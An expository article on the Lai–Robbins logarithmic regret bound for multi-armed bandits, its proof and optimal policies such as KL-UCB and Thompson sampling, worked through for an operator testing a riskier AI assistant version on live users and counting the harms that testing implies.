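# The Lai–Robbins bound on learning by trial and what it implies for testing AI systems on live users

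## Learning by trial: arms, regret and harm rates

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial. Someone has several options, does not know how good each one is, and can find out only by using them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, which takes its players' money in the long run. The model imagines a machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. A player with a limited number of pulls has to explore, which means pulling arms to learn about them, but also wants to exploit, which means pulling the arm with the best record so far. Pulling a doubtful arm gives the player information but probably a worse payoff.

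Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that a player who wants to do well whatever the true rates are must keep trying each inferior arm, and that the number of these tries must grow with the logarithm of the total number of pulls. On a slot machine, the extra pulls cost money. The same arithmetic applies when a company tests a new version of an AI assistant on its live users, but there some of the pulls may hurt somebody.

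### One operator, two assistants

Suppose an operator is going to serve 10 million sessions with an AI assistant. The version already in use, the incumbent, harms 1 user in 20,000, where "harm" means an event the operator has defined beforehand, such as medical advice that puts a user in hospital. The operator knows this rate well because the incumbent has been running for a long time. The operator's safety limit, τ, is 1 harmed user in 10,000. A new version, the candidate, is more helpful than the incumbent but, unknown to the operator, harms 2 users in 10,000.

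| | Harm rate per session | Expected harms in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.00005 | 500 |
| Safety limit τ | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Candidate | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

In bandit terminology, each version is an arm, and each session is a round, or trial, in which the operator serves one version. The total number of rounds, here 10 million, is the horizon n. An arm's harm rate is the probability that one session with it causes the defined harm, and an arm is unsafe if its harm rate is above τ. A policy is a rule for picking the next arm using only the record of past rounds, not the true harm rates. Two examples are "always use the incumbent" and "try the candidate on every hundredth session until it has harmed five people".

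The model makes the operator's task easier than it really is by assuming that harm rates stay constant, that sessions are independent, and that the operator sees at once whether a session did harm. In practice, a harm may come to light weeks later or never. The model also assumes that no session changes which arms are available in the next, which is a strong assumption when a session could end in a death or the closure of the service.

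### Regret

Regret is the expected loss from not having used the best permitted arm in every round. In the example, the candidate is over the limit, so the best permitted arm is the incumbent. Loss is naturally counted in extra harmed users. An arm's gap is how much worse it is on average than the best permitted arm. The candidate's gap is 0.0002 − 0.00005 = 0.00015, or 1.5 extra harmed users per 10,000 sessions.

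Regret then breaks up by arm. Let p(a) be the harm rate of arm a, p* the harm rate of the best permitted arm, and N(a) the number of rounds in which the operator used arm a. The expected harm from those choices is the sum of N(a) × p(a) over all arms. Using the best permitted arm throughout would have led to n × p*. Since the numbers N(a) add up to n, the second quantity equals the sum of N(a) × p*, and subtracting it leaves the sum of N(a) × (p(a) − p*). The counts N(a) themselves depend on chance, because the policy reacts to what happens, so the last step is to take their expected values:

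regret = sum over arms of (gap of the arm) × (expected uses of the arm)

Lai and Robbins set out this identity, for payoffs instead of harms, on the second page of their paper. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a plan for computer-checked proofs of bandit theory, derives it in four lines. The identity is elementary, but nearly everything later depends on it. The operator's choice of policy can change how often each arm is used but not the gaps, so asking about regret amounts to asking how often somebody has to use the inferior arm.

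Serving all 10 million sessions with the candidate gives a regret of 1,500 harmed users. Splitting the sessions evenly to the end gives 750. Never serving the candidate gives zero, but the operator doesn't know the candidate's harm rate in advance. If it had been 0.8 in 10,000, the candidate would have been within the limit and more helpful than the incumbent, and an operator who never tried it would have lost that extra help in every session. The operator decides what counts as a loss. Someone who scored the two versions on helpfulness alone would count the candidate as the better arm even at its true harm rate, and would count regret for sessions served by the incumbent. The word "permitted" in the definition rules out this scoring.

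The obvious policy between never trying the candidate and never dropping it is to test it first. The operator serves an opening batch of sessions with the candidate, keeps it if the observed harm rate is at or below the limit, and otherwise returns to the incumbent for good. If the candidate is unsafe, regret is the extra harm during the test plus the extra harm afterwards if the candidate passes by luck.

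| Sessions in the test | Extra harms during the test | Chance that the unsafe candidate passes | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7.5 | 6.7% | about 108 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 1.1% | about 31 |
| 150,000 | 22.5 | 0.2% | about 25 |
| 200,000 | 30 | 0.04% | about 31 |

The shortest test harms the fewest people while it lasts but is the worst of the four overall, because a wrong verdict then applies to almost 10 million sessions. Beyond about 150,000 sessions, further testing harms more people than it protects. The operator cannot look up this best length because it depends on the rate the test is meant to discover. A candidate that harmed 1.2 users in 10,000, still over the limit, would pass the 150,000-session test about 29% of the time. The best length also grows with the horizon, because a mistake harms more people when more sessions are still to come. The logarithm in the Lai–Robbins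 bound describes how fast the need for testing grows.

### From coins to patients

William R. Thompson first wrote about the problem in 1933, in the journal *Biometrika*, with medical trials in mind. If one drug is visibly doing worse halfway through a trial, it seems cruel to keep giving it to half of the new patients.

The version of the problem that mathematicians study today comes from a lecture by the statistician Herbert Robbins. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) started from factory inspection, where inspectors no longer used fixed sample sizes. An inspector drew a first sample from a lot, accepted the lot if the sample held few defective items, rejected it if the sample held many, and drew a second sample if the result was in between. The inspector wanted to know whether the share of defects exceeded a set level, which has the same form as the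 operator's question about the candidate. Inspection ends in a verdict, but Robbins wanted a problem without one, in which the observations themselves matter and, as Robbins wrote, "the whole problem lies in deciding how to draw the sample."

In the lecture's example, a player tosses either of two coins with unknown biases and wins a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose, on average, as much as 50 cents a toss compared with one who knows which coin is better. Robbins then looked at a simple rule that makes some use of the results, in which the player keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the long run, this player loses at most 17.2 cents a toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". That is a large improvement, but the rule would still be a poor way to run an AI service. An operator who switched versions after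 every harm would stay with the incumbent for an average of 20,000 sessions at a time and with the candidate for 5,000. A fifth of the 10 million sessions would go to the candidate, and about 300 extra users would be harmed as a result. The candidate's share would never fall, because the rule depends only on the latest session.

Robbins's better rule uses the full record. The player tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far, except in certain rounds, fixed in advance and spaced increasingly far apart, when the player must toss a particular coin. These forced tosses prevent a good coin from being dropped permanently after an unlucky start, and because they become rare, the average loss per toss shrinks to zero. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, describe how this rule became the prototype for a class of rules in control engineering. In the lecture, Robbins left open how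 far apart to space the forced rounds. Three decades later, Lai and Robbins observed that the best spacing depends on the unknown rates, and they used the accumulating data to determine it.

In 1952, Robbins mentioned "treatments" only in a list with urns and varieties of seed. In 1985, Lai and Robbins first described the problem using a slot machine, then called sequential clinical trials "a more worthy setting", with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients to treat. The terms used in machine learning and biostatistics correspond almost one for one. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* matches the "arms" of machine learning to the "treatments" of biostatistics, and "algorithm" to "design".

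Medicine was slow to adopt bandit methods. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025), a researcher who began studying bandits as a doctoral student at Yale around 1971 still considers them ideal models for clinical trials, but reports that clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Trials customarily assigned patients in fixed proportions to the end, and investigators avoided the ethical problem by not looking at the results as they came in, which the article calls unethical in itself.

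The researchers who declined had a serious reason, though. In *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) found that bandit designs had been studied extensively in theory but used little in practice, and named the loss of statistical power as a major drawback. Power is the chance that a trial detects a real difference. A policy that moves patients away from the apparently worse treatment is better for those patients, but it collects less data on that treatment and so gives a weaker basis for judging how bad it is. The operator of the AI assistant has the same difficulty, made worse because harm is so rare. If the candidate caused harm at twice the permitted rate and the operator withdrew it after 10,000 sessions, there would be a 14% chance that it had not yet harmed anyone.

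### How much one session can tell

How many uses are enough depends on how much evidence each use provides. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence that one observation gives against a false hypothesis about an arm.

Take the hypothesis that the candidate sits exactly at the safety limit, with a harm rate of q = 0.0001, when its true rate is p = 0.0002. A session that ends in harm is twice as probable under the true rate as under the false one. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for adding up evidence, it counts ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for the truth. A session without harm is very slightly more probable under the false rate, and counts about 0.0001 the other way. Harmful sessions weigh heavily and hardly ever happen, while harmless ones weigh almost nothing and happen nearly all the time. The KL divergence is the average of the two, weighted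 by how often each occurs:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Substituting the numbers gives 0.0002 × 0.693 − 0.9998 × 0.0001, or about 0.000039 per session. The operator therefore needs about 26,000 sessions with the candidate to collect one unit of evidence, enough to make the truth about 2.7 times as credible, relative to the false hypothesis, as it was before. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time yields one unit of evidence against the hypothesis that it is fair in about 50 tosses.

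The divergence is zero only when p and q are equal, and it shrinks quickly as they approach each other, so a candidate just over the limit is very hard to detect. It also depends on which rate is the true one. If the true rate were 0.0001 and the false hypothesis 0.0002, each session would add about 0.000031 to the evidence instead of 0.000039. Lai and Robbins use the same formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and their proof relies on the average evidence per observation converging to the divergence as observations accumulate.

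### Four ways to mean a safety limit

In the classical problem, an arm is bad only if it yields less reward on average than another. A safety limit adds a second way for an arm to be bad, and how much this changes the problem depends on the form of the limit.

The operator may be allowed to use an unsafe arm but incur a penalty for each breach. The limit may apply to the average over all sessions, so sessions with the safer incumbent can offset sessions with the candidate. It may instead apply to every session, so no session can use an unsafe arm. Or the harm may be irreversible, so one bad session can end the experiment or cause a loss that later sessions can't repair.

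The 150,000-session test in the table above, with its regret of about 25, keeps the expected harm rate over the full 10 million sessions at roughly half the limit. If the limit instead applies to every trial, the operator breaks it in the first session of the test.

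## The Lai–Robbins theorem and its proof

The Lai–Robbins theorem applies to the classical problem, in which every arm is permitted and the best arm is the one with the highest average result. It also applies to harm rates if the operator counts each session without harm as a success, because swapping successes and failures does not change the KL divergence between two rates.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with common outcomes than with rare harms, so suppose that version A of an assistant solves 90% of its users' problems, version B solves 80%, and the operator knows neither figure.

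### The statement

For every consistent policy and every inferior arm a, Lai and Robbins proved that

lim inf (expected uses of arm a) / ln n ≥ 1 / d(p(a), p*)

Here p(a) is the true rate of the inferior arm and p* is the true rate of the best one. The "lim inf" is the lowest value that the ratio approaches again and again as n grows without bound. So for large n, the policy has to use the inferior arm at least about ln n / d(p(a), p*) times on average.

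Each session with B yields an average of 0.0444 units of evidence against the hypothesis that B is as good as A. The reciprocal is 22.5, so the formula gives 22.5 × ln n uses of B in n sessions. B is therefore used 223 times in 20,000 sessions and 363 times in 10 million, an increase of only 140 uses for 500 times as many sessions.

Multiplying each arm's uses by its gap, and adding up the arms, turns this into a bound on regret:

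lim inf regret / ln n ≥ sum over inferior arms of (gap of the arm) / d(p(a), p*)

B's gap is 0.1, so the operator loses at least about 2.25 × ln n solved problems. If B solved 89% of problems instead of 80%, the gap would be only 0.01, but the bound would be about eight times larger, at 18.5 × ln n. Each session with a nearly equal arm loses little, but the evidence it provides shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so the operator needs so many more sessions that the total loss rises.

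The original theorem covers arms whose results depend on a single unknown number, such as a success rate. Lai and Robbins put three conditions on the possible arms. First, a better arm must produce a different pattern of results from a worse one, but the average evidence per observation that distinguishes them must be finite. Second, a tiny improvement in the better arm must change that average only slightly. Third, however good the best arm is, an arm better by an arbitrarily small margin must also be possible.

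All three conditions hold when success rates can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. They do not all hold if a rate of exactly 1 is allowed, because a single failure would prove that an arm's rate is below 1. They also do not all hold if the only possible rates are, say, 80% and 90%, because the proof needs an arm slightly better than 90% and none is possible.

### Why the policy has to be consistent

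The theorem would be false without some restriction on policies, because for any given set of rates, some policy happens to be right from the start. For example, a policy that always uses A has no regret when A is the better version. If the rates were swapped, the same policy would solve 10,000 fewer problems in every 100,000 sessions than one that always uses B, and its regret would grow in proportion to n.

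Consistency excludes such lucky guesses. A consistent policy's regret must grow more slowly than n^0.1, n^0.01 or any other positive power of n, for every possible combination of rates. Lai and Robbins used "consistent" for a weaker property, that the average result per round approaches that of the best arm. *Asymptotic Behavior of Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (2015) calls the weaker property "uniformly consistent" and the stronger one "uniformly fast convergent".

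Robbins's coin-tossing rule of 1952 shows the difference. If the forced tosses fall roughly on the square numbers, the average loss per toss shrinks to zero, but a million tosses include about a thousand forced ones, and regret grows like the square root of n. If the forced tosses are spaced much further apart, so that their number grows like ln n, the chance that the worse coin looks better after so few tosses falls only as some power of n. That power depends on the unknown biases. If it is small, the player follows the worse coin often enough for regret to grow as a power of n again.

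A test of fixed length also fails, because its chance of a wrong verdict does not shrink as n grows.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, call this assumption well accepted but "quite strong". It requires the operator to do well even in worlds the operator thinks unlikely.

### Two worlds that differ in one arm

The proof compares the true world with an imagined one. In the true world, A solves 90% of problems and B solves 80%. In the imagined world, B solves 90.1% and A is unchanged, so only sessions with B can help tell the two worlds apart.

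B is the best arm in the imagined world, so a consistent policy has to use it nearly all the time there. For any small power ε, the expected number of rounds with A must be below n^ε once n is large. If the policy uses B fewer than k times, where k is some modest multiple of ln n, A gets more than n − k of the n rounds, which is nearly all of them. The expected number of rounds with A is therefore at least (n − k) times the probability that this happens, so in the imagined world that probability cannot be much larger than n^ε / n, which is close to 1 in n for small ε.

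The next step converts this small probability into one for the true world. A complete record of n rounds lists every choice and every result. The policy chooses by the same rule in both worlds, and A's results are equally probable in both, so only B's results can make the record more probable in one world than in the other. If those results add up to L units of evidence for the true world, the record is e^L times as probable in the true world as in the imagined one.

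The ln n in the bound arises because a type of record with a probability of about 1/n in the imagined world can be common in the true world only if e^L is about n, so L is about ln n. Over 10 million rounds, the policy has to collect about 16 units of evidence against the imagined world. Ten times as many rounds add 2.3 units.

The last step is to convert evidence into a number of uses. After k uses of B, the law of large numbers puts L close to k × d, where d is the divergence between B's true rate and its imagined one. If k is clearly below ln n / d, then L almost certainly stays below (1 − ε) ln n, and a record's probability in the true world is at most n^(1−ε) times its probability in the imagined world. Records with so few uses of B are improbable enough in the imagined world that their probability still tends to zero after multiplying by this factor, so they are improbable in the true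 world too. Lai and Robbins thus proved that the probability that B gets at least about ln n / d uses tends to 1, which is slightly stronger than a bound on the average.

The choice of 90.1% was arbitrary. If B solved 91% of problems in the imagined world, the argument would give only 17.7 × ln n uses. At 90.1% it gives 22.0 × ln n, and the multiplier approaches 22.5 as the imagined rate falls towards 90%. The rate can't be exactly 90%, because the two arms would then tie. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) points out that every policy has zero regret in a tie, so such a world would not require the policy to use B.

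A's rate is the same in both worlds, so the argument works even if the operator knows that rate exactly. Measuring the incumbent well therefore does not by itself remove the need to test the candidate, although other kinds of prior knowledge can.

Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, give a reason for a good policy to stop testing when its chance of error is near 1 in n. Using the inferior arm to the end adds at most n times the gap to the regret. If the chance of doing so is below 1/n, this mistake adds at most one gap to the expected regret, however long the trial lasts. Much more testing would use sessions to prevent a loss that is already negligible, but the expected loss would grow with n if the policy tested much less.

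### The proof in one inequality

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz reduced the argument to a single inequality. It holds for every policy, consistent or not, and at every n. Let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that one can calculate from the record. Then

sum over arms of (expected uses in the true world) × (KL divergence from the arm's true results to its imagined results) ≥ d(average Z in the true world, average Z in the imagined world)

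The left side is the average total evidence in the record. Evidence adds up across rounds, and each use of an arm contributes that arm's divergence. The right side is the evidence that would remain if someone threw away the record and kept only a yes-or-no signal that comes up "yes" with probability Z. The right side cannot be larger, because summarising a record can lose evidence but cannot create it.

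To recover the theorem, let Z be the share of rounds that the policy gives to B. Only B differs between the worlds, so the left side shrinks to B's expected uses times its divergence. Call B's average share x in the true world and y in the imagined one. An elementary estimate of the right side gives

(expected uses of B) × (divergence) ≥ (1 − x) × ln(1 / (1 − y)) − ln 2

For a consistent policy, x tends to 0 and 1 − y is at most n^ε / n for large n, so the right side is close to (1 − ε) ln n minus a constant. Dividing by ln n and letting ε shrink gives the Lai–Robbins bound for this imagined world, and moving B's imagined rate towards 90% gives the full bound. An earlier short proof, in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), used the probability of a single event in each world and covered only problems with a unique best arm.

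The inequality is also useful for finite n. Suppose the operator wants a policy for one million sessions that gives B at most 1% of them, on average, in the true world, but would give A at most 1,000 sessions if B instead solved 95% of problems. The right side of the original inequality is then at least 6.78, and each session with B yields 0.140 units of evidence against the 95% hypothesis. Any policy that meets both requirements must therefore use B at least 48 times on average in the true world. The asymptotic formula gives 311 for a million sessions, but only 48 is a guaranteed minimum at this length, because the formula is exact only in the limit.

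### Results that are not yes or no

Many outcomes aren't simply successes or failures. Users may score each session, for instance, and no single number describes the whole distribution of scores. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended the theorem to distributions with several unknown parameters. They replaced the divergence to the best arm with the smallest divergence from the inferior arm's true distribution to any distribution that the operator considers possible and whose average is above the best arm's. The distribution with the smallest divergence is the hardest to distinguish from the true one. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the hardest case may lie just outside the set.) The proof is the same, except that the imagined world is chosen to be as hard as possible to distinguish from the real one. Garivier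 and colleagues showed that the result needs no conditions on the set of possible distributions.

The bound can depend heavily on the distribution of scores. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the best version averages 0.9, and the inferior version scores exactly 0.8 in every session. The most confusing alternative is a version that scores 0.8 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.9. Each score of 0.8 halves the likelihood of this alternative, so one session yields ln 2 = 0.693 units of evidence, and the bound is 1.44 × ln n uses instead of 22.5 × ln n. Over 20,000 sessions, that is about 14 uses instead of 223. The logarithm arises because the chance of a run of 0.8s under the alternative halves with each session, and after fourteen sessions it is 1 in 16,384, or roughly 1 in n.

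Cappé and colleagues proved that learning from scores between 0 and 1 never requires more evidence than learning from yes-or-no outcomes with the same averages. If the best arm already earns the top score every time, no possible distribution has a higher average, so the minimum is infinite by convention and the bound drops to zero.

### Policies that attain the bound

Lai and Robbins also constructed a policy whose expected uses of each inferior arm match the bound. In each round, the leader is the arm with the highest average among those the policy has used in at least a certain share of the rounds so far. The arms take turns as challenger. The policy computes an upper confidence bound for the challenger, the highest success rate that the arm's record does not yet rule out. If this bound is at least as high as the leader's average, the policy uses the challenger in that round. Otherwise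 it uses the leader. Because ruling out a rate takes more evidence as n increases, the policy will eventually return to a challenger it has passed over many times.

The construction showed that nobody could improve the lower bound, but it was awkward to use. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed simpler rules based on upper confidence bounds, which also performed very well in simulations with moderate horizons. A later descendant, KL-UCB, drops the leader altogether. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, give it in this form:

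1. Use every arm once.
2. Before each later round t, take each arm's number of uses N and its success rate so far, m. Find the highest rate q for which N × d(m, q) ≤ ln t.
3. Use the arm with the highest q. If several arms tie, pick any of them.
4. Add the result to that arm's record and go back to step 2.

The regret proof uses ln t + 3 ln ln t in step 2 instead of ln t, but Garivier and Cappé recommend ln t in practice. The policy doesn't need to know n in advance.

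The rule stops using an inferior arm almost as soon as the lower bound allows. Once N × d(p(a), p*) exceeds ln t, the arm's q falls below the best arm's true rate, while the best arm's own q rarely does. When t is 20,000, B reaches this point after 223 uses. For yes-or-no outcomes, Garivier and Cappé proved that the expected number of uses of an inferior arm, divided by ln n, is at most 1 / d(p(a), p*) in the limit, which is the Lai–Robbins constant. The widely used UCB algorithm replaces the KL divergence with twice the squared difference between the rates. Even when UCB is well tuned, its constant for A and B is 50 instead of 22.5.

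For harm rates, q becomes the lowest rate that a version's record does not rule out. KL-UCB therefore uses an optimistic estimate for every version, and the estimate is most optimistic for versions with very little data.

Thompson sampling, from Thompson's 1933 article, attains the same bound. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, describe the version for yes-or-no outcomes. The policy starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each arm. After S successes and F failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, a bell-like curve that narrows as the record grows. In each round the policy draws one rate at random from every arm's curve and uses the arm with the highest draw. If B has solved 80% of the problems in 223 sessions, the chance that its draw reaches 90% is a few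 in a million, so the policy will hardly use B again in a trial of 20,000 rounds.

Thompson sampling is easy to program but was hard to analyse. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that it attains the Lai–Robbins bound for yes-or-no outcomes, settling a question they describe as open since 1933. It may also have a practical advantage for live services. Agrawal and Goyal report earlier experiments in which it performed better than other methods when results arrived late or in batches. They suggest that its randomness makes it unlikely to keep repeating an early bad decision while results are pending.

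These results all concern average regret. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) restates the finding that policies with optimal average regret can still have very large regret in a non-negligible share of runs.

### Fixed rates and worst-case rates

Lai and Robbins fix the arms' rates and then let n grow. If we instead fix n and then choose the rates that cause the most regret, that regret is much larger, of the order of the square root of n.

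The table compares the Lai–Robbins formula with the regret from picking an arm at random in every round. The figures are for one million rounds, a best arm with a success rate of 50%, and an inferior arm with a slightly lower rate.

| Gap | Lai–Robbins formula, n = 1 million | Regret from picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6,908 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 69,078 | 50 |

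For the two smallest gaps, the formula exceeds the loss from random picking, so it cannot be a true minimum at this n. A million rounds are too few to tell such arms apart, but they are so similar that choosing the wrong one loses little. The most damaging gap is an intermediate one, around 1/√n, or 0.001. For rates near 50%, the evidence per round is about twice the square of the gap, so a million rounds yield only about two units. Any policy then has to make many wrong choices in at least one of the two worlds. Each wrong choice loses about 1/√n, so the total loss is of the order of √n, which here is 1,000.

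The general form of this bound, which Garivier and colleagues rederive from their inequality, covers K arms with results between 0 and 1. For every policy and every n, some set of arms causes a regret of at least √(Kn)/20, or n/20 if that is smaller. This set can be different for each n, so a policy can still have logarithmic regret on every fixed set.

*Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kulkarni and Lugosi, 1997) shows the same difficulty more starkly. It proves that for any policy and any n, there are two yes-or-no arms for which the policy does hardly better than random picking. Random picking loses half the gap times n, which may be tiny because the gap may be tiny. The paper also gives a version of the logarithmic bound for finite n, using two worlds instead of one. If n is large enough, given the gap and the divergence, every policy has a regret of nearly the Lai–Robbins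 size in at least one of the two worlds.

A single policy can have both kinds of guarantee. According to *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Audibert and Bubeck's MOSS algorithm of 2009 was the first to keep worst-case regret within a constant multiple of √(Kn). Agrawal and Goyal proved that Thompson sampling attains the Lai–Robbins constant and keeps worst-case regret within a constant multiple of √(Kn ln n). *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) presents a policy that achieves the best order in the worst case and the best constant for fixed rates. The policy applies the KL-UCB rule to each arm until that arm has been used about (n/K)^(1/5) times, then switches to a MOSS-like rule for that arm.

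### Before the logarithm sets in

At small n, regret grows almost in proportion to n. Garivier and colleagues proved this for every policy that uses the best arms at least as often as random picking would. Such a policy gives an inferior arm at least half of an equal share of the rounds as long as n is at most 1/(8d), where d is the arm's divergence from the best one. For two arms with success rates of 50% and 49%, this phase lasts at least 625 rounds, and in simulations with Thompson sampling it seemed to last longer. For A and B the guarantee covers fewer than three rounds, because the difference between them shows so quickly. The policy then begins to detect the differences between arms, and regret settles into logarithmic growth only after this transition. Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may often never reach that stage, especially with many arms.

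Even in fairly long trials, good policies can do better than the "lower bound" seems to allow. Garivier and Cappé simulated two arms with rates of 90% and 80%, like A and B, in 50,000 runs of up to 20,000 rounds each. KL-UCB used the inferior arm clearly less often than 22.5 × ln n. Part of the reason is that after nearly 20,000 uses, A's q is still about 91%, not 90%, so B loses the comparison after about 180 uses instead of 223. Garivier and colleagues found a larger gap for Thompson sampling with six arms whose rates ranged from 0.5% to 5%.

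Their analysis explains the discrepancy. The true minimum is ln n / d minus a correction of the order of ln ln n, which becomes negligible relative to ln n, but extremely slowly. In their explicit bound, the correction includes 9 × ln ln n, where they chose the 9 for convenience. That term alone is larger than ln n until n passes about 25 trillion. For an operator with 10 million sessions, the Lai–Robbins formula is therefore a good guide to how the need for testing grows, but a guaranteed minimum has to come from the underlying inequality.

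## How many harms the bound implies when harm is rare

Version B in the last example failed one user in five. In the opening example, the incumbent harms one user in 20,000 and the candidate one in 5,000, and these much lower rates change the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose these two versions differ only in harm rate, so the best arm is the one that harms less. We leave aside for now the case of a fixed safety limit, which would change the rate the candidate is compared with.

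### Harms depend on the ratio, sessions on the rates

Let p* be the best arm's harm rate and let the inferior arm's rate be r times as high, so p = r × p*. Harmful sessions contribute p × ln r to the KL divergence. Harmless sessions contribute (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)), and because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, this term is close to p* − p. Adding the two gives

d(p, p*) ≈ p ln r − p + p* = p × (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

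For the incumbent and the candidate, the approximation is off by less than 0.01%.

The theorem puts the expected uses of the inferior arm at about ln n / d or more when n is large. Each use does harm with probability p, so the expected number of harms is p times the expected number of uses, and p cancels:

expected harms from the inferior arm ≈ ln n / (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

When harm is rare, the number of harms the bound implies depends on the two rates only through their ratio. If both rates were ten times lower, each harm would be just as strong as evidence, but the operator would wait ten times as long for each one.

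The table applies the formula to 10 million sessions (ln n is about 16.1) and an incumbent that harms 1 user in 20,000. The column of extra harms gives the regret.

| Candidate's harm rate relative to the incumbent's | Harms from the candidate | Extra harms | Sessions with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 | 10 | 23,000 |
| 4 times | 25 | 19 | 127,000 |
| 2 times | 83 | 42 | 834,000 |
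| 1.5 times | 223 | 74 | 2.98 million |
| 1.1 times | 3,662 | 333 | 66.6 million |

The candidate in the running example is in the second row. The formula gives it 127,000 sessions, a little over 1% of the total, in which it harms about 25 people. If the incumbent harmed 1 user in 200,000 and the candidate 1 in 50,000, the candidate would still harm about 25 people, but over 1.27 million sessions. The horizon matters much less than the ratio of the two harm rates. With a billion sessions instead of 10 million, the candidate would harm about 33 people. The number of candidates matters more because the bound applies to each inferior arm separately, so ten candidates like this one would harm about 250 people in total.

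The approximate divergence above is exactly the one Lai and Robbins derived for the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a large batch of trials when events are rare. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, used the same approximation for online advertisements, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and few of those who click buy anything. They wanted to identify the best advertisement with a stated confidence, not to limit regret. The existing optimal methods repeatedly re-solve an optimisation problem even when few new events have occurred. Treating sales as Poisson counts made the calculation 6 to 12 times faster but required 1% to 13% more samples.

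A policy that uses a cruder measure of evidence can do very badly when harm is rare. The UCB algorithm replaces the KL divergence with twice the squared difference between the rates, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes is never larger than the divergence. For the incumbent and the candidate, it is about 2,800 times smaller. Even a well-tuned UCB would give the candidate roughly 44% of the 10 million sessions, causing about 660 extra harms instead of 19.

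### When the trial is too short for the formula

The last row of the table cannot be a forecast, because it assigns the candidate 66.6 million sessions in a trial of 10 million. Serving the candidate in all 10 million sessions would harm 550 people, 50 more than the incumbent would. The formula gives 3,662 people harmed and an excess of 333.

A candidate that is only 10% more harmful than the incumbent yields about 2.4 units of evidence over all 10 million sessions, and the proof of the theorem needs about 16. If the operator split the sessions evenly, the candidate would be expected to cause 275 harms and the incumbent 250, a difference that chance alone often produces. The logarithmic regime has not begun at this horizon, because the formula gives the candidate more sessions than there are until the horizon exceeds about 75 million. With this incumbent and 10 million sessions, the same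 problem arises whenever the ratio of the candidate's harm rate to the incumbent's is below about 1.26. If harm is rarer still, it arises at higher ratios too. A candidate that harmed 1 user in 500,000, against an incumbent's 1 in 2 million, would need 12.7 million sessions, more than the 10 million available.

Such a trial is closer to the early phase that Garivier and colleagues described, in which regret grows almost in proportion to n. For the 10% difference, their guarantee covers the first 516,000 sessions. The candidate gets at least a quarter of those sessions under any policy that always uses the best arm at least as often as random picking would. An operator who starts the candidate on 1% of traffic is outside the guarantee, but only because this operator would serve a better candidate just as rarely.

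The 25 harms in the fourfold case are not a guaranteed minimum at this horizon either. The finite-n inequality of Garivier and colleagues gives a guaranteed minimum once the operator specifies what a good policy must achieve. Suppose the operator requires that the candidate get at most 2% of sessions on average if it harms 1 user in 5,000, and that the incumbent get at most 1% on average if the candidate harms only 1 in 40,000. In the first case, any policy that meets both requirements serves the candidate at least 18,300 times on average, and so harms an average of at least 3.7 users with it. The true minimum for these requirements may be higher. The ratio formula is best read as the approximate number of harms from a policy that also meets such requirements at every longer horizon.

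### If the best version never harms anyone

The implied number of harms falls as the ratio rises. It is 4.5 when the candidate is a hundred times as harmful as the incumbent, and 1.3 when it is a million times as harmful. If the incumbent never does harm, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer has a logarithmic term.

If the best system never causes harm, a single harm from a rival proves that the rival is worse, so the KL divergence is infinite and the lower bound drops to zero. The conditions of Lai and Robbins exclude this case.

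*A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Maillard, Munos and Stoltz, 2011) covers the case where one version never does harm. It studies a form of KL-UCB that breaks ties in favour of the version with the better average so far. The lowest harm rate that KL-UCB cannot rule out is zero for a version that has harmed no one, but above zero for a version that has harmed even one person, however many harmless sessions it has had. For the harmless version this rate is always zero, so the policy never goes back to a version that has done harm. Each bad version therefore harms at most one person, and K versions cause at most K − 1 harms over any horizon, which is half the bound the paper states.

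*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), which is about players who are ruined when their starting budget runs out, contains the same count. According to the paper, a player can achieve zero regret if one arm never loses and the budget is above K − 1. The player runs an ordinary UCB policy while the budget is above that level, and otherwise uses only arms that have not yet lost. The reserve of K − 1 covers one loss on each of the other arms.

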